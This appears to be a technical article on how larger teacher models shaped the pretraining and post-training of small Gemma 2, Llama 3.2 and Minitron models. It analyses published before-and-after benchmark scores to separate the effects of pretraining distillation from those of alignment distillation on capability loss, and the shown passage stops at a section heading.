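# Separating pretraining logit distillation from alignment distillation in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron small models

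## Two stages at which a small model can learn from a larger one

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Developers of small language models rely on it heavily. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, where B means billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and NVIDIA's Minitron models each learned from a larger model twice, first while learning to predict ordinary text and again, at least in part, while their developers were turning them into assistants. Their benchmark scores fall little in the later stage, and some rise. The later teacher may not be the only reason, because the earlier one had already shaped the models.

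### Pretraining and post-training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it, and its parameters are adjusted to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes as more next-token prediction on a smaller, better-chosen body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but may well respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

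Post-training fixes that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is next-token prediction again, but on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer labeled.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. The assistant-to-be then writes answers of its own, and training pushes up the average of

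reward(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, and π_ref a frozen copy called the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that copy, and β sets the rate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and works on the pairs directly. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, its loss is

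−log σ( β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the model raises the preferred answer, relative to where the reference model had it, by more than it raises the rejected one. Both methods therefore measure from the reference model, so anything that happened to the model before preference training is part of the calculation.

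### Training on a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining the target at each position is "one-hot": probability 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for every other token. Pretraining logit distillation puts the teacher's probabilities there instead. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, give the loss as

−Σ P_T(x|context) log P_S(x|context)

where P_T is the teacher's probability for token x, P_S is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

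In this example, the vocabulary has three words, and the text continues "The cat slept on the" with "mat". The table gives the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each word. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the student's probability minus the target, so training pushes each logit by the target minus the student's probability.

| Next word | Student | One-hot target | Teacher's target | Push from one-hot | Push from teacher |
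|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| piano | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The one-hot target treats "floor" and "piano" as equally wrong, while the teacher's target raises "floor" a little and lowers "piano". The student could eventually learn this from ordinary text if it saw enough sentences about cats on floors, but most contexts never recur. With a teacher, one pass over a sentence gives the student information that it would otherwise need many similar sentences to learn.

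A distillation loss and an ordinary pretraining loss are not directly comparable, so models trained with them have to be compared on held-out text or benchmarks. With natural logarithms, the one-hot loss in this example is −log 0.50 = 0.69, and the distillation loss is −(0.60 log 0.50 + 0.30 log 0.25 + 0.10 log 0.25) = 0.97. The higher distillation loss does not mean the student is worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this loss into the teacher's entropy, meaning how spread out its probabilities are, and the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. Here these are 0.90 and 0.07. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, so a perfect copy of the teacher would still have a loss of 0.90.

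Forward KL sums P_T log(P_T / P_S), and reverse KL sums P_S log(P_S / P_T). Both are zero for a perfect match, but they penalize different errors more heavily. A student that gives the three words probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10 has nearly ruled out "floor". Its forward KL is 0.78 and its reverse KL is 0.32, because forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability and reverse KL by the student's, which is close to zero for "floor". A student that gives "piano" too much probability (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) has a higher reverse KL (0.31) than forward KL (0.23).

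Developers can also blend the two kinds of target. He et al. weight the ordinary loss by 1 − α and the KL term by α, so that α = 0 is ordinary pretraining and α = 1 uses only the teacher's targets.

### Larger models in post-training

Alignment distillation is the use of a larger model during post-training, and it comes in three forms that transfer rather different things.

The simplest method is to have the teacher write the answers and fine-tune the student on them. This requires only text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose probabilities are not public, and it need not share the student's vocabulary. *Zephyr* (2023) set out to align a small open model "entirely through distillation" and reported a 7B model comparable to 70B chat models trained with human feedback. The weakness is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post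 from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that when the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a context it wasn't trained on and drifts further with every token. Song and Zheng cite a bound from older work on imitation learning in which, in the worst case, an error rate of ε per step produces a total error that grows with ε times the square of the answer's length.

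On-policy distillation addresses this problem by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher supplies its probabilities for each token of that text, and training reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities, typically measured by reverse KL. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4B student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic (the correct answer is zero, because they melt). A 235B teacher heavily penalizes the tokens that begin each wrong line of thought, but barely penalizes the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable by then. The penalty reflects disagreement with the teacher at each token, not whether the answer is correct. Song and Zheng point out that even a strong teacher can mislead the student when it has to continue from the student's mistake.

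A larger model can also act only as a judge, scoring whole answers or picking the better of two. The student gets no answers to copy and no token probabilities, so it receives far less information per answer than it would from a probability for every token. The larger model's role is easy to overlook because the recipe may still be called RLHF. The Gemma Team used a reward model an order of magnitude larger than the model being trained, in a recipe that also included the other two forms of learning from a larger model. People may have supplied the preference labels, but a much larger network generalised from them, and its scores also reflected what it had learned in pretraining. Whether this counts as distillation is partly a matter of taste, but it has to be included in any account of what a small model learned from larger ones.

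### Capability cost

The capability loss from post-training is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's score on the same test under the same conditions. Many writers call it the alignment tax. It is negative when post-training raises the score.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines nearly the same quantity over a whole suite, as the difference between the reference model's average normalised benchmark score and the aligned model's. Its starting point is different, because a reference model has usually been through SFT already, so the result leaves out the effect of SFT.

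Averages can also hide large differences between tests. In He and colleagues' experiments, post-training raised the score of a 1B model with no teacher in mid-training from 40.4 to 67.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same model fell from 56.7 to 53.3 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and from 43.6 to 32.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination. Its capability cost was therefore −26.6 on GSM8K, 3.4 on TriviaQA and 11.3 on MMLU. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found a similar spread after DPO. Averaged over eight training runs, scores dropped by 0.55 on an extraction task, which was too small to detect, by 3.52 on a task in the data format JSON, and by 30.16 on a routing task. Even a negative cost doesn't prove that nothing was lost, because post-training can teach new mathematics and erase old facts at the same time, and the subtraction gives only the net change.

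The idea of an alignment tax predates all of these models. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that aligning an advanced AI would add, and Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used the phrase for what is lost by insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the tax at different model sizes. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a long prompt, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and tested whether it made the models worse at other tasks. On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores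 slightly, by an amount that did not depend much on model size.

The coding results fit the common summary that the alignment tax affects small models but not large ones, while the Lambada results fit it less well. A prompt caused this tax, not a round of post-training.

### The inference and the comparison it needs

The inference tested here starts from the expectation that small models should lose considerable capability in post-training. Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron lose little, and larger models helped with their post-training. The conclusion drawn is that alignment distillation causes little capability loss, and may be the reason small models can be aligned without losing more.

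A reader could draw this inference from the published scores, and its premises have sources. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, write that small models may suffer an alignment tax after RLHF, probably because they lack capacity, and call guidance from an aligned larger model a "promising strategy". Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026) repeat both points in *CTPD*. Both groups ran their own experiments, and neither uses the three families' scores as evidence.

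One of those experiments already casts doubt on the first premise. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with plain DPO and no teacher at that step, its average on a leaderboard of capability tests rose from 42.00 to 42.70, so there was no loss in the average score for a teacher to remove. Perhaps DPO on a small dataset has only a mild effect, or perhaps it matters that Llama 3.2 1B had learned from larger models during pretraining.

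Earlier distillation can change how much a model loses in later training. He and colleagues mid-trained several 1B models with or without a teacher, then gave them all the same post-training, without further distillation. On the average of three tests of factual recall, the model without a teacher fell by 2.8 points during post-training. A model that had learned from a 7B teacher by forward KL fell by 1.6, and one with a 13B teacher fell by 0.6. Someone who saw only the last model's scores before and after post-training might have credited its small drop to the post-training, which was the same for every model. The model with the 7B teacher lost less than the undistilled one partly because it started post-training lower, at 29.0 against 30.3, and both finished at about 27.4.

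Distillation may also make later alignment less effective. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that distillation prunes rare behaviours from a model, and that preference training then struggles to restore them. The RLHF formula above shows why, since the penalty for producing a desirable answer grows without limit as the reference model's probability of giving it approaches zero. In their experiments with SmolLM2, a family of small open models, models aligned after distillation earned lower rewards than those aligned before it. A model aligned after distillation could therefore lose little capability simply because alignment had changed it little, so when a model's capability loss is small, it is worth checking how much alignment changed its behaviour.

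To keep the two influences apart, write K(p, a) for the capability cost. Here p is 1 if the model had pretraining distillation and 0 if it did not, and a is 1 or 0 in the same way for alignment distillation. With B(p) for the base model's score and A(p, a) for the score after post-training,

K(p, a) = B(p) − A(p, a).

The published models supply K(1, 1). The surprise at how low it is comes from a silent comparison with K(0, 0), the cost one would expect for a small model that never had a teacher. That difference has two parts:

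K(0, 0) − K(1, 1) = [ K(0, 0) − K(1, 0) ] + [ K(1, 0) − K(1, 1) ].

The first bracket is what pretraining distillation saves when post-training uses no teacher. Only the second bracket, which compares a = 1 with a = 0 at the same p, measures the effect of alignment distillation. The inference attributes the sum of both brackets to alignment distillation.

Holding p fixed also simplifies the measurement. If both post-trained models start from the same base model, B(1) cancels, and K(1, 0) − K(1, 1) is just A(1, 1) − A(1, 0), the gap between the two post-trained models on the same test. The same comparison on a base model trained without a teacher gives K(0, 0) − K(0, 1), which may be different. A teacher in post-training might help a student more if the student had no teacher in pretraining, or less if the student is not yet capable enough to learn from it.

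The two stages are not always as separate in practice as they are in the notation. He and colleagues used post-trained, instruction-following models as teachers in mid-training, a choice they describe as increasingly common. A student of such a teacher may pick up some of an assistant's habits before post-training begins, in which case p = 1 already includes a little of what a is meant to measure.

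## What each model family took from a larger model, stage by stage

Whether a pretraining teacher passed on some of an assistant's habits depends on which model the teacher was. NVIDIA names nearly every model it used, Meta names the pretraining teachers of Llama 3.2 but not the source of its post-training answers, and Google DeepMind names no teacher. Llama 3.2 and Minitron also inherited weights from larger models, which the two-stage picture leaves out. Their developers cut parts away from those larger models before training the smaller ones with a teacher.

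### Gemma 2

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, and only the two smaller ones were pretrained with a teacher model. The 2B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, with the teacher's probabilities as targets. The 27B model trained on 13 trillion tokens by ordinary next-token prediction. The Gemma Team distilled for a very long time, hoping to get the effect of more text than it had, whereas developers often use distillation to shorten training.

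The best evidence that this worked is a small controlled experiment in *Gemma 2*. The team trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 with the teacher. A second experiment measured perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Compared with training from scratch, using a 7B teacher lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a 200M model, from 19 to 17 for a 400M model, and from 17 to 15 for a 1B model. The distilled 400M model therefore had the same perplexity as the 1B model trained from scratch.

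Those are large gains, but the benchmark comparison holds the number of tokens fixed rather than the amount of computation, and running a 7B teacher over 500 billion tokens takes extra computation. The released 2B model also trained on four times as many tokens, and the gap may have been narrower by then. The team cites the improvement from Gemma 1 2B to Gemma 2 2B as further confirmation, with the average over all benchmarks rising from 44.2 to 48.7 on fewer tokens. That is weaker evidence because the architecture also changed.

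Both experiments stop at the base model, so they don't show how much a pretraining teacher changes the capability lost in post-training. If the team had put the two 2B models through the same post-training and published the scores, readers could have calculated this.

The Gemma 2 team calls the pretraining teacher only "a large language model". The best clue to its identity is that they paired a 7B teacher with a 2B student to keep a ratio similar to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". This probably means Gemma 2 27B taught the 9B model, since it has the right size and belongs to the same release. If so, the 9B model's teacher had no pretraining teacher of its own. The remark does not show whether the same model taught the 2B, or whether the teacher was a base model or an assistant.

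The post-training teacher was probably a different model. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used a mix of real and synthetic prompts, and a larger model wrote most of the answers. The same model was the teacher for on-policy distillation. This description seems to cover all three sizes. If so, the 27B model learned from answers by a model larger than any in the Gemma 2 family. The reward model for the 9B was about ten times its size, which would be around 90 billion parameters. Google's Gemini models are the obvious candidates, but the team does not name them in this role.

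The 27B model had no teacher in pretraining but apparently had one in post-training (p = 0 and a = 1 in the notation above). It is the only member of the three families without a pretraining teacher, but it is not a clean control for the smaller models because it is at least three times their size and was trained on more text.

Some parts of the recipe could reduce the drop in capability without a teacher model. The Gemma Team averaged the weights of models from several runs with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which may cancel some of the accidental damage from each run. The team also removed synthetic examples with mistakes, such as a model giving the wrong name for itself, and kept examples that encourage hedging and refusal after finding that they improved factuality without hurting other metrics. A small drop in capability would therefore be partly due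 to how the team selected its data.

### Llama 3.2

Meta made the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), it began with structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network instead of scattered individual weights. Meta did all the pruning at once, with no retraining between cuts. It then trained the pruned models to recover the lost performance, using logits from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as token-level targets. The 8B model was therefore both the source of the weights and a teacher. In the announcement, Meta does not explain how it combined the two sets of logits, and it includes no comparison with a 1B model built without them.

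Post-training consisted of several rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and that answer becomes training data. Meta also says it generated and blended synthetic data for summarization, rewriting, instruction following, reasoning and tool use, but it does not name the model that generated the data. It describes the recipe as similar to the one for Llama 3.1, which Meta's Llama Team documents at length in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

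The Llama Team used the 405B Llama 3.1 flagship to improve the 8B and 70B models during post-training, and models generated most of the fine-tuning data. The team gives the most detail about code, for which it generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples. Training on data from a larger, more competent model significantly improved the 8B and 70B models. Training the 405B model on its own data did not help and sometimes made it worse, so the team began running the generated code against tests and having the model fix what failed.

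Training on a larger model's answers improved Llama 3.1 8B's coding, which is evidence that alignment distillation can help a student that had no pretraining teacher. The 8B model had learned by ordinary next-token prediction. The Llama Team gives no figures for the improvement, though, and a gain in coding doesn't show that a teacher preserves the student's other knowledge.

People had more influence on the preference data. Annotators compared answers from two different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the preferred answer to improve it. DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but that gap can widen even while both become less likely. So in the DPO stage the Llama Team added an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, which helps to stop its probability from falling. Like the Gemma Team, it also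 averaged models from different runs.

The mixture of tasks may matter as much as whether a model or a person wrote the answers. About 8 percent of the Llama 3.1 fine-tuning examples in the main "helpfulness" mix were exam-like, and another 36 percent were code, reasoning or tool use. Post-training on that mixture teaches some of what capability benchmarks test, so it is less surprising if scores fall only slightly or even rise. The same might have happened with human-written answers.

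How well the term "alignment distillation" fits Llama 3.2 depends on details that Meta leaves out. In Llama 3.1, rejection sampling drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest chat model, usually the best checkpoint of the previous round. If Meta did the same with the 1B model's own checkpoints, the student was learning from its own best answers, and the only outside help came from the reward model, whose size is unknown. If a 70B or 405B model wrote the answers, this was alignment distillation in its simplest form. This seems likely for at least part of the data, given how Meta had treated the 8B model two months earlier. But Meta's description contains no sign of on-policy distillation or of teacher probabilities in post-training. The label is therefore less certain for Llama 3.2 than for Gemma 2, and citing Llama 3.2 as proof of what alignment distillation can do relies on an inference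 about the recipe.

### Minitron: a student cut out of its teacher

NVIDIA's Minitron models come in two generations. For the first, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues cut NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B to 8B and then to 4B (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024). For the second, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues applied the method to other companies' models, cutting Llama 3.1 8B to two 4B versions and Mistral NeMo 12B to 8B (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024).

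To decide what to cut, the researchers ran 1,024 text samples through the large model and recorded how strongly each component responded. They scored attention heads (which move information between positions in the text), neurons in the feed-forward layers, and embedding channels (the coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer). For each component, they averaged the size of its response over the tokens in each sample, then took the square root of the sum of the squared averages. For example, a neuron with averages of 3 and 4 on two samples would score 5. They then removed the lowest-scoring components and shrank the weight matrices to match. The procedure takes little compute because it needs only forward passes.

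Width pruning makes a model's layers narrower, while depth pruning removes entire layers. The researchers choose which layers to remove by taking layers out and measuring how much performance drops. In the second generation of Minitron, the width-pruned 4B model kept all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B but made them narrower, while the depth-pruned model kept 16 layers at full width. The width-pruned model was generally better. Its base version scored 41.2 on GSM8K, compared with 16.8 for the depth-pruned one.

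Pruning does a great deal of damage at first, but retraining quickly repairs most of it. When Muralidharan and colleagues pruned the 15B model's width to match the shape of an older 8B model, the pruned model's KL divergence from the teacher was 6.33. Retraining on 1.8 billion tokens cut it to 0.37. A model of the same shape with random weights started at 12.27 and reached only 2.34 after the same training. The pruned model had evidently kept a lot that would have taken much longer to learn.

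The same researchers also tried to find out how much of the benefit comes from the weights and how much from the teacher. They trained several 4B models, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run except the one on 400 billion tokens used the same amount of computation. HellaSwag, one of the two tests, asks which continuation of an everyday scene is most plausible. Both tests have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

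| Starting weights | Training targets | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary text | 150B | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Random | Ordinary text | 400B | 48.23 | 26.24 |
| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary text | 150B | 50.85 | 24.57 |
| Pruned from 15B | Teacher's probabilities | 100B | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Teacher's probabilities | 100B | 52.04 | 42.45 |

The pruned weights added 4.6 points on HellaSwag and almost nothing on MMLU, while the teacher then added 13.2 points on MMLU and almost nothing on HellaSwag. The two clearly have different effects, and a model that has both benefits from each, but these results don't establish that common sense comes from the weights and knowledge from the teacher. A small model can stay at chance on MMLU for a long time and then improve quickly, so the pruned model without a teacher may have been close to a rapid rise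 in its score.

The last two rows are relevant to Llama 3.2. Going from 15B to 4B in one step removes 73 percent of the weights, and Muralidharan and colleagues suspected that such a large cut loses important abilities. Stopping at 8B on the way added 4.6 points on MMLU. Meta removed more than four-fifths of the 8B model in one step to make the 1B, so the 1B may have kept less from its original weights than the 3B did and depended more on its teachers.

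The table doesn't include a model trained from random weights with distillation. Sreenivas and colleagues tested this combination when they compared validation loss across four ways of training their 8B model: random weights with distillation, random pruning with distillation, careful pruning with ordinary training, and careful pruning with distillation. Careful pruning gave a much better start than random weights, and distillation worked better than ordinary training.

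For Llama 3.2 and Minitron, p = 1 therefore means both pruned weights and a teacher's targets. Their token counts can mislead because they leave out the larger model's training. The 4B models made from Llama 3.1 8B trained on 94 billion tokens, and the 8B model made from Mistral NeMo trained on 380 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the models pruned from it kept part of the result. If a small model keeps its abilities in post-training, one possible reason is that those abilities sit in weights shaped by far more text than the small model itself was trained on.

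### Minitron: correcting the teacher, then copying it

For the second generation, unlike the first, NVIDIA had no access to the text on which the original models had been trained. It had to distill on its own data, and the original models, which came from Meta and Mistral AI, were poor teachers on that data. Sreenivas and colleagues suspected that word pieces occurred at different frequencies in the two datasets. Their remedy, teacher correction, is to train the large model briefly on the new data before distillation, with a low learning rate and about 100 billion tokens. NVIDIA gives a figure of 94 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, and its *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B Model Delivers Unparalleled Accuracy* (2024) gives 127 billion for Mistral NeMo 12B.

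Correction lowered the validation loss by more than 6 percent. Its effect on the teacher's benchmark scores was small and mixed. Mistral NeMo's score rose from 69.0 to 70.1 on MMLU and from 42.6 to 47.9 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but fell from 65.1 to 62.3 on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Running correction alongside distillation, so that the student learns from a teacher that is still being corrected, worked about as well.

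During distillation, the student trained only on forward KL. The researchers dropped the ordinary next-token loss because of first-generation experiments on an existing 8B model, where forward KL alone gave a validation loss of 2.107 and adding the ordinary loss gave 2.117. On a depth-pruned 8B model, reverse KL gave a loss of 2.665, against 2.155 for forward KL. Muralidharan and colleagues note that other groups had found reverse KL better for instruction-following. The best divergence may therefore differ between pretraining and alignment distillation. If so, an experiment that used the same one for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

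The 8B student scored higher than its corrected teacher on two tests, with 58.5 against 55.7 on GSM8K and 36.2 against 23.8 on HumanEval, a test of Python programming. Sreenivas and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which seems plausible. The choice of text affects what the student learns even when the loss contains only a teacher's probabilities, so in pretraining too, it can be wrong to credit the teacher for a student's results.

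The distillation text itself included some material that most people would class as post-training data. Sreenivas and colleagues distilled on NVIDIA's continued training set for Nemotron-4. *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes adding "benchmark-style alignment examples" at the end of training so that the model would respond better to such questions. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related recipe with 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers, of which 0.26 billion were chat. A 15B model trained on 300 billion more tokens of the original mixture averaged 51.5 over four tests. The average was 54.3 when training switched to a mixture with the question-and-answer data for the last 50 billion tokens.

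The model card for NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base* confirms that its continued training set included a small portion of question-answering data, without giving the share. The "base" model in any comparison before and after post-training had therefore already been trained to answer questions. Its starting score may already include some of the benefit that post-training usually brings. Post-training may also have changed it less than it would change a model trained only on documents, leaving less room for harm.

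### Minitron: the alignment recipe and its sources

All the second-generation models went through the same alignment. Sreenivas and colleagues fine-tuned them first on mathematics and code, then on general instructions, and finished with two rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). This method comes from the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) and is a relative of DPO. Write g for the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss given earlier, which measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. DPO's loss keeps falling as g grows. RPO instead gives g a target,

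g* = η [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ]

where r is a reward model's score and η sets the scale. The loss is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability σ(g*) of "yes" and the other with σ(g). It is zero when g = g*. If two answers are almost equally good and g* is 0.5, DPO will still push g as far as it can, while RPO pulls it back once it has passed 0.5.

This matters in two ways for how much capability the student loses. The student has to reproduce the size of each reward difference as well as the ranking, so the reward model is more of a teacher than it is in DPO. The method also doesn't reward unlimited movement away from the reference model, so the student may lose less capability regardless of who wrote the answers. Good results for Minitron could come from the larger model, the form of the loss, or both.

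In the post on the 8B model, NVIDIA states that Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward were used together to generate the alignment data. The 8B model thus had a pretraining teacher about one and a half times its size and a post-training teacher, from a different family, about 40 times its size. The second teacher provided text and preference scores but no token probabilities.

The earlier instruct models had a slightly different source. Muralidharan and colleagues fine-tuned their 4B model on the data that NVIDIA had used to train Nemotron-4 340B, and NVIDIA did the same for the first instruct versions of the 4B models made from Llama. These students therefore learned from the outputs of the models used to train Nemotron-4 340B rather than from those of the finished 340B assistant.

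The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* states that models generated more than 98 percent of the alignment data. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, generated the data for the first iteration, and an intermediate 340B assistant trained on Mixtral's data generated it for the second. The intermediate assistant was already better than Mixtral because it had a stronger base model. The NVIDIA team concluded that a student can surpass its teacher, and that with the same data a stronger base model gives a stronger assistant. If that also holds for small models, good scores after alignment may depend heavily on the quality of the base model.

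The preference data also included prompts from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics test. For problems with known answers, the NVIDIA team marked correct responses as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected, so these preferences did not depend on a larger model's judgment. The model card for NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Instruct* cites this report for its alignment technique, so the 8B model was probably trained on similar problems. A higher GSM8K score after alignment would then be partly due to training on the same kind of problem.

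### Whether the pretraining teachers were already assistants

A post-trained teacher could make the two stages harder to separate, as in He and colleagues' mid-training experiments. Minitron is the only family for which the documents mostly rule this out. Sreenivas and colleagues started from the Base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B and corrected them on the continued training set. The first generation's teacher was Nemotron-4 15B, after pretraining and continued training. None of the three had gone through a separate alignment stage at NVIDIA, although all had been trained on the small portion of alignment-style text.

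Meta refers only to "the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models", each of which exists as a base model and as an assistant. Meta probably used the base models, since it pruned and retrained during the pretraining stage and ran its whole post-training recipe afterwards, but the wording permits either. The Gemma Team doesn't indicate whether its larger model was a base model or an assistant.

Muralidharan and colleagues also mention the possibility of pruning an already aligned model and retraining it on part of the alignment data. A small assistant made this way would inherit its alignment through its weights. It would have no base model of the same size for comparison, so the capability cost as defined here could not be calculated.

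### What the developers disclose

Later small models have not made the separation easier. Google DeepMind's 2025 Gemma 3 report describes pretraining distillation for every size, including the 27B, so the family no longer has a large model trained without a pretraining teacher. The report is more precise about the method: the student learns from a sample of 256 logits per token. It describes the post-training teacher as a large instruction-tuned model but still does not name it.

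The table covers the 2024 models. "Random" means that the developers describe no pruning or other inherited weights.

| Family | Starting weights | Pretraining teacher | Post-training teacher | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Random | Unnamed; probably Gemma 2 27B for the 9B | Unnamed larger model for answers and token probabilities; reward model about ten times the student's size | Names of all teachers; whether the pretraining teacher was a base model |
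| Gemma 2 27B | Random | None | Apparently the same recipe, with a teacher larger than 27B | Names of the teacher and the reward model |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Pruned Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Unnamed; a larger Llama 3.1 model is likely for some of the data | Author of the synthetic answers; size of the reward model; whether the pretraining teachers were base models; how their logits were combined |
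| Minitron 8B and 4B | Pruned Nemotron-4 15B, with the 4B cut from the 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | For the 4B, the data behind Nemotron-4 340B, mostly written by Mixtral and an intermediate 340B model | Share of alignment-style text in pretraining |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | Pruned Llama 3.1 8B Base | Llama 3.1 8B Base after correction | The same data for the first instruct versions; later the recipe shared with the 8B below | Share of alignment-style text; exact data for the later versions |
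| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | Pruned Mistral NeMo 12B Base | Mistral NeMo 12B Base after correction | Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct for answers, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward for scores | Share of alignment-style text; size and mixture of the alignment data |

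## Measuring the capability cost from published scores

Developers published MMLU scores from before and after post-training for ten models in these families or directly above them. *Gemma 2* covers three sizes. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2, which NousResearch reposted, covers the 1B and 3B models and Llama 3.1 8B. Sreenivas and colleagues cover four Minitron models. A negative cost means that the score rose after post-training.

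| Model | Pretraining teacher | Base MMLU | Post-trained MMLU | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 52.2 | 56.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 71.3 | 72.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 75.2 | 76.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 32.2 | 49.3 | −17.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 58.0 | 63.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 66.7 | 69.4 | −2.7 |
| Minitron 4B | Yes | 58.6 | 59.3 | −0.7 |
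| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth-pruned | Yes | 58.7 | 61.2 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width-pruned | Yes | 60.5 | 59.9 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | Yes | 69.5 | 70.4 | −0.9 |

Nine of the ten capability costs are negative, and the tenth is tiny. The two models without a pretraining teacher also gained, so a pretraining teacher isn't necessary for a negative published cost, at least at 8B and above.

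Developers published before-and-after scores on four other tests, for some of the models.

| Model | MBPP | GSM8K | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.2 → 36.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.4 → 59.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.6 → 67.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | – | – | 32.8 → 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | – | – | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 → 72.8 | 48.6 → 83.8 | 24.8 → 72.6 | 79.7 → 83.4 |
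| Minitron 4B | 28.2 → 57.4 | 24.1 → 65.1 | 23.3 → 39.6 | – |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth-pruned | 30.7 → 60.3 | 16.8 → 71.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, width-pruned | 32.4 → 65.1 | 41.2 → 79.8 | – | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 43.8 → 72.5 | 58.5 → 87.1 | 36.2 → 71.3 | – |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the ARC-Challenge scores come from Meta and the rest from NVIDIA, which copied the post-trained MBPP score from Meta. All of these scores rose after post-training, and the Minitron models gained between 28 and 55 points on GSM8K. That is roughly what one would expect from a recipe that begins with fine-tuning on mathematics and code. NVIDIA also changed the test conditions, giving the base models five worked examples before each GSM8K problem and the post-trained models none.

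### Why a rise does not prove a zero cost

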